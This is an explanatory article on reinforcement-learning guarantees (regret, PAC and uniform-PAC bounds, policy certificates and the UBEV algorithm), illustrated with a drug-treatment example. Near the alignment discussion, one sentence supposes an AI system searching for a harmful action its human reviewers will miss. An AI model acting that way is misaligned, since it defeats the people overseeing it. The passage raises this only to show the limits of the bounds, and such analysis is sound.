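# Per-episode guarantees in reinforcement learning: uniform-PAC bounds and policy certificates

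## Episodic reinforcement learning and how a learner's mistakes are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The learner observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new situation that depends partly on that action. In episodic reinforcement learning, this happens in separate rounds of fixed maximum length, called episodes. When an episode ends, the learner starts over in a new one but keeps what it has learned.

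Drug treatment is a convenient example, which Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) also use in *Policy Certificates*. Each patient is one episode. A program recommends treatment for a series of patients with the same illness, observes how each one fares, and adjusts its recommendations for the next. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, model real steroid dosing as a problem of this type, with 24-hour time steps. Their system learned from hospital records, so it never tried out a dose on anyone. The program in the example has no such records, so it learns from the patients it treats, and some of them will get a treatment that turns out to be poor.

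### The decision process

At each step of an episode, the patient's state is everything the program records about them at that moment, such as their temperature, blood pressure and the drugs they have had so far. The program then picks an action, for instance no drug, a low dose or a high dose. The horizon, H, is the largest number of steps in an episode. With one decision a day and five days of treatment, H = 5. S is the number of possible states and A is the number of actions.

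This set-up is called a finite-horizon Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes it using lists of states and actions, together with transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P_h(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s at step h, given action a, will be in state s′ at the next step. The reward r_h(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The learner knows which states and actions exist, but not the transition probabilities.

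A policy, written π, gives an action for each state at each step. The best action can depend on the step as well as the state. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) gives the example of tutoring software, where spaced practice may suit a student whose exam is weeks away, while intensive drill may suit a student with the same knowledge whose exam is tomorrow.

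The return of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, on average over everything that chance can do:

ρ(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], with all actions chosen by π.

To keep the numbers plain, suppose that the only reward in the treatment example is a 1 at the last step for a patient who has recovered. The return is then simply the probability of recovery. Write ρ★ for the return of the best possible policy and π_k for the policy that the learner plays in episode k. The optimality gap of that episode is

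Δ_k = ρ★ − ρ(π_k).

If the best policy would cure 80% of patients and the current one cures 65%, the gap is 0.15. The gap cannot exceed 1 in this example, but it could be as large as H if every step gave a reward of up to 1.

The gap is a property of the policy, not of the individual patient. Each patient either recovers or does not, so the realised reward is 1 or 0, and a patient may recover even under a bad policy. The learner observes only realised rewards, so it cannot see the 0.65 directly. The 0.80 is even harder to determine because it concerns a policy that nobody has yet identified.

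Anyone who had the transition probabilities could compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Let V_h(s) be the best return still obtainable from state s at step h, with V after the final step equal to zero. Then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′), and V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) over all actions a.

The best action is the one with the largest Q. Many learning algorithms run this calculation with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities, but a frequency from three patients is far less reliable than one from three thousand.

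### Confidence intervals, optimism and sudden drops

A confidence interval quantifies that difference. It is a range, computed from data, that contains the true value with a stated probability. For a recovery rate estimated from n patients, with n fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true rate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, this is ±0.43 after 10 patients and ±0.043 after 1,000.

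Most algorithms with strong guarantees act as if each uncertain value were at the top of its interval, an approach called optimism. In a simplified case with one decision per patient, suppose an old drug has cured 700 of 1,000 patients and a new one 5 of 10. The top of the old drug's interval is about 0.74 and the top of the new drug's is 0.93, so an optimistic learner prescribes the new drug. If the new drug keeps curing half of its patients, the top of its interval falls below 0.74 after 32 patients in all, and the learner goes back to the old drug. Optimism makes sense because patients do well if a high estimate is right, and if it is wrong, acting on it produces the data that correct it.

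When an episode has several steps, the same idea enters the backward calculation as a bonus. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in UCBVI, a widely used algorithm. UCBVI adds to each Q_h(s, a) a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state and action, and caps the result at the largest reward still obtainable.

Suppose the new drug cures only half of patients and the old one 70%. Before the learner switches to the new drug, the gap is zero. For the next 22 patients it is 0.2, and nothing in the previous patients' outcomes gave warning of it. The learner's own estimate gives no warning either, since the optimistic figure of 0.93 is at its highest just as the policy gets worse. Longer episodes can make matters worse, because an untried action may lead to states in which the learner has no data on any later action.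 Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "bad part" of the process from which the way back may be long. In the episodic setting the damage ends with the episode, but it still affects the patient treated in that episode.

Such drops also occur in practice. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes uneven progress as a persistent feature of training, which the usual stabilising techniques reduce but do not eliminate. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a robot policy that adds random noise to its movements as it learns. In all three runs in which the system learned how much noise to add, its success rate collapsed within the first forty training iterations. Exploration does not explain every case. *The Open Ant* (2026), on a small walking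 robot, reports an unexplained fall in performance after about 40 hours of continual learning in a simulated run; in some runs, performance fell almost to zero before recovering.

### Regret

The most common way to grade a learner is to add up what it loses. Its regret after K episodes is the sum of the optimality gaps:

R(K) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K.

Regret came into reinforcement learning from the multi-armed bandit problem, a simpler task with a single repeated choice, like that between the two drugs. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer made it a standard measure for decision processes with many states. They wanted to measure performance during learning, unlike work that judged only the policy a learner ends up with. In their setting, the learner acts in one unbroken run, and its regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn on average over T steps and the reward the learner collects.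 (Their paper uses "episode" for the stretch between two updates of the policy.) Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all decision processes that are plausible given the data, picks the most favourable one and plays its best policy. They proved that its regret grows no faster than about √T.

In the episodic setting, no learner can guarantee expected regret below the order of √(H³SAK) across all problems of a given size. Zamir and colleagues proved in October 2026 that their variant of UCBVI matches this rate once K is large enough. At this rate, the average gap per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

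Earlier algorithms reached that rate only up to logarithmic factors, which the notation Õ omits. Writing f = Õ(g) means that f is at most a constant times g times some power of the logarithm of g. In the comparison by Zamir and colleagues, the bound for the original UCBVI carries an extra log K and the bound for another algorithm, Euler, an extra (log K)³. For K = 1 million episodes, these factors are about 14 and 2,600, so two bounds that look identical in Õ notation can differ a great deal. The bounds describe only what has been proven, and the algorithms may do better in practice.

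### The PAC bound

The second tradition counts a learner's mistakes instead of adding up its losses. Its name, "probably approximately correct" or PAC, comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of supervised learning. Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reinforcement-learning version the form that later work adopted. Building on an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, the thesis bounds the number of time steps at which a learner is exploring rather than acting near-optimally, and this bound does not grow with the length of the run. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) brought the results of this line into one framework, and Dann and Brunskill counted episodes instead of time steps.

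Choose a tolerance ε. An episode whose optimality gap exceeds ε is a mistake at level ε, and N_ε is the number of such episodes over the learner's whole, possibly endless, run. A PAC bound is a limit F with

P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ,

where F may grow only polynomially in S, A, H, 1/ε and the logarithm of 1/δ. The failure probability δ applies to the run as a whole. If many hospitals each ran the learner with δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty, on average, would see more than F mistakes. Dann and Brunskill proved a bound of order H²·C·S·A/ε² for their algorithm UCFH, up to logarithms, where C is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of mistakes that the bound allows.

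Some authors use PAC for a different guarantee. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to mean that after a stated number of episodes the learner outputs one policy within ε of the best. This doesn't limit the mistakes made on patients during those episodes. The mistake-counting definition is the relevant one here.

### What the totals leave out

Suppose that the program has treated a million patients and its regret is 1,000. It might have given 1,000 patients a policy that was certain to fail where the best policy was certain to succeed, and treated the other 999,000 perfectly. Or it might have had a gap of 0.001 for every patient. Either way, on average, about 1,000 patients who would have recovered under the best policy did not. In the first case, a doctor who knew which 1,000 patients to take over could have prevented nearly all of the harm, whereas in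 the second, taking over any 1,000 patients would have prevented only about one failure on average.

A learner with low regret may also never stop failing patients completely. Suppose a learner gives the worst treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and the best treatment to everyone else. Its regret after K patients is √K, or 1,000 after a million patients, and no learner can guarantee a slower order of growth. Yet it will keep giving some patients the worst treatment for as long as it runs. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make the general point in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a learner with an optimal regret bound may still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

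A PAC bound excludes that history, but it doesn't count gaps below ε. If ε is 0.1, a learner whose gap is 0.05 for every patient makes no mistakes, yet its regret after a million patients is 50,000. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill point out that many PAC algorithms behave much like this by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. UCFH, for example, takes ε as an input and stops updating its statistics for a state and action after a preset number of observations. The count also doesn't depend on how far a gap exceeds ε, so gaps of 0.11 and 1 each count as one mistake. Strehl, Li and Littman acknowledge that their definition doesn't limit when the learner acts poorly, or how poorly.

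| History of a million patients | Regret | Mistakes at level 0.1 | Mistakes at level 0.01 | Mistakes at level 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1 for 1,000 patients, 0 for the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gap of 0.001 for every patient | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Gap of 0.05 for every patient | 50,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of mistakes in a run depends on the level at which they are counted. The learner with a gap of 0.05 makes no mistakes at level 0.1 and a million at level 0.01. Uniform-PAC bounds, a later refinement, limit the mistakes at every level at once. But even counts at every level describe the whole run, and a doctor with a patient waiting wants to know about the next episode. In a blog post on the 2019 work by Dann, Li and colleagues, the Stanford AI Lab expresses this concern as two questions: what return to expect from the policy in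 the next episode, and how far that policy is from optimal. A policy certificate is the learner's answer to both, given before the episode starts. If the answer is poor, a doctor could choose the treatment personally. In automated customer service, another example from the same work, the company could charge less. Whether certificates can be correct, tight enough to be useful and early enough to act on is a separate question from how fast the learner improves.

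## Uniform-PAC: one bound on mistakes at every accuracy level

An ordinary PAC bound limits a learner's mistakes at one level ε and sets no limit on smaller gaps. In 2017, Dann and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion that covers every level at once. They call a learner uniform-PAC for a failure probability δ if

P(N_ε > F(ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ.

N_ε is again the number of mistakes at level ε over the whole run, and F(ε) must be polynomial in the same quantities as an ordinary PAC bound.

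Because the words "for some ε" are inside the probability, a uniform-PAC bound with δ = 0.05 means that at least 95% of runs stay within the limit on mistakes at every accuracy level. With ten ordinary PAC bounds at different levels, each with δ = 0.05, different runs could break different bounds, so up to half of all runs might break at least one. A uniform-PAC bound also doesn't require choosing in advance which gap is small enough to ignore.

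Suppose the limit for the treatment program, where no gap can exceed 1, is F(ε) = 100/ε². The 100 is for illustration, and proven limits are far larger. In a run that keeps to this limit, at most 400 patients ever get a policy with a gap above 0.5, and at most 10,000 get one with a gap above 0.1. The limit also implies that the kth-largest gap is at most 10/√k, so the thousandth-largest is at most 0.32.

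### What happens in a run that keeps to the limit

Theorem 3 of the 2017 paper shows, among other things, that a uniform-PAC learner's gaps converge to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. For every ε > 0, the learner makes only finitely many mistakes, so after the last one every gap is at most ε. Neither an ordinary PAC bound nor a regret bound guarantees this convergence. However, convergence does not limit when the last mistake occurs, so a bad episode may still come late.

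In a tabular problem, the learner can stop making mistakes altogether. The number of policies is finite, so unless all are equally good, there is a smallest positive gap, g. Every suboptimal episode has a gap of at least g, so it counts as a mistake at every accuracy level below g. The bound on mistakes at a level just below g therefore limits the total number of suboptimal episodes.

Suppose the old drug cures 70% of patients and the new one 50%, with one decision per patient. Then g is 0.2, and at most 100/0.2² = 2,500 patients ever get the worse drug, however many people the program treats. Each loses 0.2 in expected cures, so regret never passes 500. Under an ordinary PAC bound at ε = 0.25, the program could give everyone the worse drug.

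Longer episodes weaken this result. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, there are 3⁵⁰ policies (about 7 × 10²³), and some may differ from the best one only in a state that hardly any patient reaches. If g is 0.0001, the limit on suboptimal episodes is ten billion.

### From mistake counts to regret

A uniform-PAC bound also limits regret. Consider an episode with a gap of 0.3. It is a mistake at level 0.1, at level 0.29 and at every other level below 0.3, but at no level from 0.3 upwards. Its gap therefore equals the length of the range of levels at which it counts as a mistake. Adding these lengths over the first K episodes gives

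R(K) = ∫ N_ε(K) dε,

where ε runs from 0 to the largest possible gap and N_ε(K) is the number of mistakes at level ε among those K episodes. That number cannot exceed K and, in a run that keeps to the limit, it cannot exceed F(ε). So

R(K) ≤ ∫ min{K, F(ε)} dε.

This is the area under the curve F, cut off at height K, when the number of mistakes is plotted against ε.

With F(ε) = 100/ε² and a million patients, the curve meets the cut-off at ε = 0.01. The rectangle to the left of that point is 0.01 wide and a million high, so its area is 10,000. The area under the curve from 0.01 to 1 is 100 × (1/0.01 − 1/1) = 9,900. Regret after a million patients is therefore at most 19,900.

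| Range of levels | Limit on mistakes at the bottom of the range | Most that the range adds to regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 1,000,000 (everyone) | 10,000 |

About half of the allowance comes from the lowest range, where the gaps are too small for a doctor to notice in any one patient. A doctor would most want to prevent gaps above 0.5, and the part of those gaps that lies above 0.5 adds at most 100 to the allowance. Achieving low regret is therefore almost separate from making few serious errors, although the same curve limits both.

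For any K of at least 100, the same calculation gives 2√(100K) − 100. Four times as many patients roughly double the regret bound, to 39,900 for four million. Theorem 3 extends this to limits of the form C₁/ε + C₂/ε². Up to logarithms, regret is then at most of order √(C₂K) plus the larger of C₁ and C₂, for all K at once. No learner can guarantee slower growth than √K, so the bound's dependence on K is the best possible, up to logarithms.

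Steier gives the same integral but says that each mistake at level ε has a gap of at most ε, when by definition the gap is more than ε. The integral is correct because an episode with a large gap counts at every level below that gap.

### Why the older bounds do not give this

Dann and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a PAC bound at a single accuracy level is much weaker than a uniform-PAC bound. They construct a learner that plays the worst possible policy for as many episodes as the PAC bound allows, then switches permanently to a policy with a gap of exactly ε. If the bound allows 100/ε² such episodes and ε = 0.1, the first 10,000 patients have a gap of 1 and all later ones have a gap of 0.1. Regret after a million patients is 109,000, and every further million adds 100,000.

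If a designer knew that exactly a million patients were coming, the best choice of ε would be about 0.058, but the bound on regret would still be about 86,000, more than four times the uniform-PAC bound. In general, a PAC bound of order 1/ε² gives a regret bound of order K^(2/3) at best, where K is the number of episodes, and only for one value of K, which depends on ε.

The learner that fails patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, although its regret is only √K. Another construction in Theorem 2 shows that this can happen with much lower regret. Let L(K) be any bound that grows to infinity, however slowly, and let ε > 0 be the gap of any suboptimal policy. The learner plays the best policy except in episodes where L(K)/ε reaches a new whole number, when it plays the suboptimal one. Each of these episodes adds ε to the regret, and there are at most L(K)/ε of them by episode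 K, so the regret is at most L(K). Because L(K) grows to infinity, the learner plays the suboptimal policy infinitely many times.

If the ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of K and the bad policy has a gap of 1, patients 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on get the bad policy. That is only 19 of the first million, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example, but the number still grows without limit.

Nobody could build either learner without already knowing how good each policy is, so the two constructions show what the bounds permit, not necessarily what real algorithms do. Dann and colleagues argue, however, that the algorithms of the time had versions of both faults. Removing the stopping rule from those with PAC bounds would not have helped, because their confidence intervals held for only a finite number of episodes. UCRL2 and UCBVI, which have regret bounds, use a bonus that contains the logarithm of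 the number of episodes so far. When the learner stops taking an action, the action's visit count stays fixed while the logarithm keeps growing, so its optimistic value eventually rises enough for the learner to try it again. This happens infinitely often, even with plainly bad actions. Dann and colleagues therefore had to design a new algorithm, UBEV, to show that a learner can meet their criterion.

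### Why some runs may settle on the wrong policy

A learner that stops trying an action that looks bad spares patients from it, but can no longer find out whether the action was good after all. Theorem 1 shows that no learner can have both a finite PAC bound at small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than K on every problem with two actions and success-or-failure rewards. Expected regret here is the average over all runs, including those in which the guarantee fails.

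The proof compares two situations that are hard to tell apart. The new drug cures 50% of patients in situation 1 and 70% in situation 2. The old drug cures 60% in both, so giving it to someone yields no information about which situation holds.

Suppose the learner has a PAC bound at some level below 0.1, with δ = 0.05. In situation 1, every patient who gets the new drug has a gap of 0.1, so each is a mistake at that level. Therefore, with probability at least 0.95, the learner gives the new drug to at most a fixed number N of patients.

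The records of such a run could also occur in situation 2. A patient on the new drug fails to recover with probability 0.5 in situation 1 and 0.3 in situation 2, so a failure is 0.6 times as likely in situation 2, while a recovery is more likely. Any set of records with at most N patients on the new drug is therefore at least 0.6^N times as likely in situation 2 as in situation 1. So in situation 2, the learner has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.6^N of abandoning the better drug after at most N patients.

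That number may be small, but it is above zero. In each such run, everyone who gets the old drug loses 0.1, and this continues forever. The average regret over all runs is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.6^N × 0.1 × (K − N), which grows linearly with K. A learner can avoid this only by trying every action infinitely often, which a finite PAC bound at small ε rules out.

In the proof, the probability of permanent failure is 0.6 to the power of N, which is about 0.6% if N is 10. But the illustrative limit of 100/ε² allows 10,000 mistakes at levels near 0.1, and 0.6 to the power of 10,000 is a decimal with more than 2,200 zeros after the point. Theorem 1 shows that the probability is above zero, and δ is an upper limit on it. The actual probability within that range depends on the algorithm and the problem.

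A doctor reading the records of a failed run would find nothing wrong. The old drug cured 60% of patients, as expected, and the new drug did badly in its few trials. In situation 1, a run with the same records has made the right choice. Only more trials of the new drug could distinguish the two cases, and the learner has stopped running them.

### What δ means for a thousand learners

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own uniform-PAC learner with δ = 0.05. On average, up to 50 of these learners may exceed the bound on mistakes, and any that do may keep a wrong policy permanently. We can't tell from the guarantee which learners these will be.

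If the hospitals instead pooled all their patients in one learner, they would learn faster, but with probability up to 0.05 that single run would fail and give all 1,000 hospitals the wrong policy.

This is compatible with Theorem 3, which guarantees small regret only in runs that stay within the limit. Theorem 2 covers a simple case, a learner that decides at the start, with probability δ, to play a bad policy forever and otherwise plays the best one forever. Its regret is zero in a fraction 1 − δ of runs. But if δ is 0.05 and the bad policy's gap is 0.2, its average regret over all runs is 10,000 after a million patients and keeps growing at the same rate.

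In theory, the limit grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ. If the limit is proportional to that logarithm, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 makes it about 3.3 times as large. The bound on the average number of failures among the 1,000 hospitals then falls from 50 to 0.05.

### Learners that choose at random

Theorem 1 is less general than its wording suggests. In October 2026 Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, pointed out that its proof assumes a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action given the same records. A randomised policy might give a patient the new drug with probability 1%. If the new drug is worse by 0.1, the policy's gap is 0.001, which does not count as a mistake at level 0.01. The learner can therefore keep trying the new drug forever without exceeding its allowed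 number of mistakes, so the proof's step from few mistakes to few trials fails.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, works this way. In the version that Sukenik and Merlis analyse, the program draws a random number for each drug from a bell curve centred close to the drug's observed recovery rate. The curve narrows as data come in. The patient gets the drug with the higher number, so a drug that has done badly becomes less and less likely to be chosen, though its chance never reaches zero.

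Sukenik and Merlis prove that the learner's expected number of mistakes at level ε is at most of order A³/ε² on every bandit problem with A actions. Because this expectation is finite at every level, the learner's gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. A uniform-PAC bound guarantees this only with probability at least 1 − δ. Sukenik and Merlis also prove that no deterministic learner can have a finite expected number of mistakes at every level on every such problem.

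Some of this improvement comes from how randomised policies are scored. Over an endless run, the number of patients who draw the worse drug under a 1% policy still grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The mistake count leaves them out because it is based on the policy's average over its random choice. The finite average also gives weaker limits for small δ. If a learner makes 1,000 mistakes on average, that guarantees only that it makes over 20,000 with a probability of at most 0.05, and over 20 million with a probability of at most 0.00005. The results so far cover one decision per patient, and Sukenik and Merlis leave problems with several steps to future work.

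### The "gold-standard" claim and its reception

Dann and colleagues considered uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" of theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning. A single uniform-PAC bound yields a PAC bound at every accuracy level, a regret bound of the best order in K, and convergence to the best policy. They added that algorithms built on confidence intervals usually need little extra work to achieve it, since the designer replaces the usual intervals with ones that hold at all sample sizes. Sukenik and Merlis object that the algorithm still has a fixed chance of failing forever, as it does under an ordinary PAC bound.

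*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a uniform-PAC bound for problems in which a linear function of d features approximates the values of policies. The bound allows d²H⁶/ε² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. When the approximation is imperfect, the bound counts only episodes whose gap exceeds a fixed floor by more than ε. The gap may therefore stay as large as the floor in every episode, and regret may grow in proportion to K.

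Uniform-PAC has also come up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The Alignment Forum post *worst case thinking in ai alignment* distinguishes reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it can. One commenter pointed to "quantile-case" performance, which lies between the worst case and the average. Engineers who run large online services routinely measure it, for instance by tracking the time within which 99% of requests get an answer. The commenter thought that theorists had mostly neglected it and listed the 2017 work among the exceptions. In the commenter's rough summary, uniform-PAC means that the gap at quantile p grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − p).

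Under the illustrative limit, 99% of a million patients have a gap of at most 0.1 and 99.9% have one of at most 0.32, which is consistent with that summary. But the summary omits δ, which acts as a second quantile, taken over runs instead of episodes. A typical run might give tolerable gaps for 99% of a hospital's patients, but a hospital could still be one of the 50 whose learner has failed.

How well a uniform-PAC bound can replace worst-case reasoning depends on why you expect the worst. The post explains that cryptographers assume a pessimistic setting so that a solution will also work in easier ones. A uniform-PAC bound is worst-case in this sense, since it holds for every decision process of a given size, including the least favourable. Another reason in the post is that something may be working against you, such as an AI system searching for a harmful action that its human reviewers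 will miss. The bound offers little protection against such an opponent, because its proof assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. An opponent who can change them during the run can cause mistakes long after the learner should have stopped making them.

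## UBEV, the first uniform-PAC algorithm

Dann and colleagues designed UBEV, short for "upper bounding the expected next state value", to meet their own uniform-PAC criterion. It is an optimistic algorithm much like UCBVI and differs mainly in the width of its confidence intervals.

### How earlier algorithms fail

Suppose again that the old drug cures 70% of patients and the new one 50%, with one decision per patient. A learner scores each drug by its observed recovery rate plus a bonus of √(ln k / n), where k is the number of patients so far and n is the number who got that drug. This is a simplified version of the bonus in UCRL2 and UCBVI. Once thousands of patients have had the old drug, its score is close to 0.7, so the learner goes back to the new drug whenever that drug's bonus exceeds 0.2, which happens when its n is below 25 ln k. About 345 of the first million patients get the new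 drug, and every tenfold increase in patients adds another 58. Regret is low, at about 69 lost cures in the first million patients, but the number of mistakes at level 0.1 grows without limit.

The simpler version of UCBVI in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses a bonus of 7H·ln(5SAT/δ)/√n, where T is the total number of steps in the run. Fixing T in advance gives a guarantee that ends after T steps, but if T grows as the run continues, the algorithm again retries suboptimal actions forever.

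UCFH has the opposite problem, because it stops updating its statistics after a preset number of visits. Dann and Brunskill needed that limit because their proof divides the failure probability δ among a finite number of updates, which leaves no share of δ for further updates.

A uniform-PAC learner therefore has to keep using new data forever, with intervals that remain valid forever, and yet give up on bad actions.

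### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Hoeffding's interval is valid for a single sample size n, fixed in advance. A learner that recomputes the interval after every patient has a small chance of error each time, and over an endless run these chances add up. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem of probability, the average of n independent observations with standard deviation σ differs from the true mean by almost σ√(2 ln ln n / n) infinitely often. So an interval that shrinks like 1/√n will, with probability 1, eventually miss the true mean.

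The simplest fix is to give the check at sample size n a failure probability proportional to δ/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the total failure probability can stay within δ, and the intervals shrink at a rate of √(ln n / n). Dann and colleagues note that this would be enough for a uniform-PAC bound.

They used a tighter construction. It groups the sample sizes into blocks, from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Doob's maximal inequality limits the chance that the average strays too far anywhere within a block, at little more cost than a single check at the end of it. The proof then gives the jth block a failure probability proportional to 1/j². Since n observations fill only about log₂ n blocks, the ln n in the width becomes ln ln n. The resulting half-width in UBEV is

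φ = √( [2 ln ln max{e, n} + ln(18SAH/δ)] / n ),

where n is the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state at a given step. The "max" only prevents trouble when n is very small.

The number of episodes does not appear in this formula, so an action's φ stays the same until the learner takes that action again and n increases. In the two-drug example with δ = 0.05, φ falls below 0.2 after about 250 patients on the new drug. If that drug has cured half of them, the learner never gives it again, however many patients follow.

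The double logarithm matters less than the name suggests. In the published reviews of the paper by Dann and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the block argument was already common in statistics and bandit research, and noted that an older technique, the Laplace method, gives narrower intervals except at huge sample sizes. A calculation with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05 supports the point about interval width. It allows each interval a failure probability of about 1 in 72,000, which is its share in UBEV's proof.

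| Visits to the action | Hoeffding, valid at one sample size | Laplace method, valid at all | UBEV, valid at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.395 |
| 10,000 | 0.0244 | 0.0281 | 0.0412 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 |

With these numbers, UBEV's interval is narrower than the Laplace interval only after about 10²⁶ visits. UBEV's guarantee requires an interval that depends on the action's own visit count, and the Laplace interval also does. The reviewer first recommended rejection but later raised the score, saying the paper combined known ideas well.

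### One episode of UBEV

UBEV's only tuning input is δ. It needs neither a target accuracy nor a planned number of episodes, though it must know H. It keeps three running totals for each combination of state, action and step: the number of visits, the sum of rewards, and the number of times each possible next state followed.

Before each episode it works backwards from the last step, as if it were solving a known problem. For each state and action at step t, it computes

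Q = min{1, r̂ + φ} + min{max Ṽ, V̂ + (H − t)φ}.

Here r̂ is the average reward observed so far, V̂ is the average optimistic value of the states that followed, and max Ṽ is the largest optimistic value of any state at the next step. The factor H − t is the most reward the remaining steps can give. UBEV then chooses the action with the largest Q in each state and records that Q as the state's optimistic value. It plays the resulting policy for one episode, updates the totals and plans again.

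Suppose a five-day treatment problem has 10 states and 3 actions, and the program is designed for rewards that come only on day 5. On day 4, it has given a high dose to 100 patients with fever. The next day, 60 of them were in a better state, whose optimistic value of 0.9 is the highest of any state, and the other 40 still had fever, which has a value of 0.4. The average V̂ is 0.7 and φ is 0.37 at δ = 0.05, so the sum is 1.07. The cap reduces this to 0.9, which is the same estimate the high dose would have with no data. After 10,000 patients with the same proportions, φ is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.74.

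Many earlier algorithms replanned only when some visit count had doubled. UBEV replans after every episode, so it uses each observation immediately. UCRL2 and UCFH put a range around the transition probabilities, which are S separate numbers for each state and action. UBEV instead puts a range around the expected value of the next state, a single number, which saves a factor of S in the bound at small ε. Azar and colleagues used a similar idea in UCBVI, but they assumed that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, which lets UCBVI pool data across steps. UBEV lets the probabilities differ between steps, as they might when a drug works on the first day of an illness but not on the fifth, so it has H times as many quantities to estimate.

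### The theorem

Theorem 4 covers every decision process with S states, A actions and H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes at level ε is, for all ε > 0 at once, at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S},

up to logarithmic factors. For ε below 1/(S²A), the factor after the dot is at most 2, and the bound grows in proportion to S. For ε above about 1/(SA), the factor is S, so the bound grows with S².

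The conversion from mistake counts to regret then gives a regret of order H²(√(SAK) + S³A²) after K episodes, again up to logarithms.

### Why the bound holds

The proof first sets aside the runs in which an interval at some point misses the true value it estimates, or a visit count falls far below the number expected under the policies used. The time-uniform intervals keep the total probability of such runs within δ, even though there are infinitely many chances to fail.

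In all other runs, UBEV's optimistic value is at least the best possible return, so the gap is at most the amount by which UBEV overestimates its own policy. For example, if UBEV computes an optimistic value of 0.95 for its policy and the policy's true return is 0.65, the best possible return is at most 0.95 and the gap is at most 0.30. This bound doesn't require knowing the best policy.

The overestimate is a sum over all combinations of state, action and step. Each term is the probability that the policy reaches the combination, multiplied by the error in the estimate there. That error is at most of order H√(S/n), ignoring logarithms. No error exceeds H, and a policy uses only one action per state and step, so the combinations that the policy reaches with probability below ε/(3H²S) add at most ε/3 in total.

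For the remaining combinations, the proof must show that the learner has visited them often enough. Dann and colleagues call an episode "nice" if every combination that the current policy is likely to reach was also likely enough under past policies. In a nice episode, each of these combinations has at least a quarter of the visits expected from the past policies. In any other episode, the current policy is likely to reach some combination that past policies rarely reached. Each such episode adds to that combination's expected visits, so the combination can keep only a limited number of episodes from being nice. In total, at most about S²AH³/ε episodes are not nice, up to logarithmic factors.

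The remaining episodes are the nice ones with a gap above ε. In each of them, the errors at well-visited combinations must add up to more than 2ε/3. Squared errors shrink like 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows only like ln n, so the squared errors over all these episodes add up to at most order S²AH⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. Each bad episode contributes at least a constant times ε² to that total, so there can be at most about S²AH⁴/ε² of them. This pigeonhole step gives the second half of the minimum in the theorem. A longer argument, which compares the estimates with the fixed values of the best policy, removes one factor of S when ε is small.

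The level ε appears only in this counting, not in the algorithm or the definition of a failed run. The same counting argument therefore applies at every ε to the same set of runs, as a uniform-PAC bound requires.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Dann and colleagues also state that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have a PAC bound better than order SAH³/ε². Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved this lower bound in full, with an extra factor of ln(1/δ), and extended it from finding one good policy to counting mistakes.

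Their proof uses a problem in which one choice among many is slightly better than the rest. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses the step at which to leave it. It then moves through a tree of states to an end point and takes an action there. The action leads to a good state with probability ½ and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from a fixed step onwards, so the learner loses no reward by waiting. One combination of end point, action and step has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state.

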